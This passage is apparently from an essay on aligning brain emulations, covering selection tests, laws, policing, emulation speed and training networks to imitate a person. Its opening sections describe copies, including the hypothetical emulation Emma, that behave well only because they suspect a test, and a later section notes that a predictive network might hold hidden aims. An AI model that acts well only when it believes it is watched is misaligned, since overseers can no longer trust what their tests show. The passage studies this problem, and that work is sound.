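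Operators who test copies of an emulation and keep those that behave well might keep some that are only pretending. Suppose that out of 100 copies, 10 come to care about shopkeepers, 30 behave well because they suspect a test, and 60 steal. If operators keep every copy that doesn't steal, only a quarter of those they keep will be sincere. If a second, different test exposes 20 of the 30 pretenders, half of the remaining copies will be sincere. Further tests will help only if the remaining pretenders sometimes stop pretending.

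In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from thousands of people's brain scans. The company often tricks her into believing that she has escaped, then gives her what look like opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she makes a bad choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. Unlike a prisoner, Emma doesn't remember the earlier tricks. But she knows as much about the world as an ordinary person, so she could still work out that she might be in a test and behave well until the company released her.

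Operators could use similar tests to choose between people. They could put each emulated candidate in charge of a simulated country, without telling them it was simulated, and replace anyone who became a tyrant. If the candidates believed the country was real, their behavior would be better evidence about the effects of power than anything Feygin and colleagues could observe in living volunteers.

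### Laws and surroundings

*Superintelligence 22* quotes Hanson's argument that people worry too much about whether intelligent machines will share their values. Someone who had to move to another country would care much more about finding friends, decent work, affordable goods and protection from crime than about how its people answered a survey about values. Hanson thinks machines' values likewise matter little if the machines keep to laws that both sides accept and get what they want by trading. He argues that even if they became vastly more capable than humans, people could live among them like retirees whose neighbours respect their property.

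This is a reasonable way to deal with the thief while he is no more powerful than anyone else. Like the shop cameras, it controls what he does and mostly leaves his values alone, so it works only if someone can enforce the law. Dearnaley thinks that policing greatly enhanced uploads would require a well-aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest of them. If so, people would have to solve AI alignment before they could safely use emulations to avoid it.

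Early emulations probably couldn't run much faster than about five times human speed, which would make them easier to police and make it harder for a bad one to outwit everyone else. It would also leave them less time for safety research. Salamon imagined emulated researchers running a thousand times faster than humans, giving a country with a four-year lead 4,000 years of thinking time to make AI safe. At five times human speed, it would have 20 years. One participant in the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* feared that people would abuse emulations on private servers without anyone noticing. That would be difficult while each emulation needed about 20,000 advanced chips, but it would become easier as computing improved.

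Some rules could limit the damage without altering anyone's mind. Dearnaley suggests that all copies of a person should share the original's single vote, so a vindictive man could not win an election by copying himself a million times. Shulman's uniform police force would be much more powerful, with perhaps one officer for every other resident. Shulman says it could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. A flaw in the officers' saved state, or in the people who chose it, would be very hard for anyone else to correct.

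Surroundings can also change values slowly, as self-directed jobs did for some employees over ten years. An emulation running at five times human speed could have ten years of experience in two years. It might become more considerate after years of responsibility for others, but it might also learn to enjoy being in charge.

### Training a network to imitate the emulation

Operators could also train an ordinary neural network to behave like the emulation, then correct the network by fine-tuning. According to the 2026 memo, this imitation could take fairly little training if the network can learn from the activity of separate brain regions. If the network can learn only from what the person says and does, it gets much less information and training takes longer.

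*Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes a way to do this without emulating the brain first. A network would learn to predict a living person's actions, partly from recordings of her brain. At first the recordings would be made so soon before each action that the network could read off a decision she had already made. The trainers would then use recordings from earlier and earlier before the action, so the network would have to learn how she makes decisions. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* proposes practising on language models by training one network to copy another from noisy, incomplete information about its internal activity. Researchers could check the copy closely because they would have full access to the original.

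A network that predicts a person well might still have different aims. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares it to an alien actress, who would have to be smarter than the human she was playing to predict everything the human would do. The proposer hopes that detailed brain data would make it easier for the network to simulate the person than to act the part. The proposer would also train the network from scratch rather than start with a large language model, which might already be much smarter than the person.

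A network trained only on the thief could be harder to correct because, like his brain, it might contain no honest character for fine-tuning to select. Starting with a language model would probably make fine-tuning easier, but more of the resulting behaviour would come from that model rather than from the thief.

Slow changes are another difficulty. To learn how his beliefs develop over a year, the network might need a record of a whole year of his life. Running at five times human speed, the emulation would need 73 days and about $70 million to produce that record. A network trained on shorter records could pass every test for a week and still go wrong months later.

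If fine-tuning produced a network that reliably returned lost wallets, it might be quite safe to use. But its developers would have made it safe with the methods they already use on language models, and the emulation would mainly have supplied training data.
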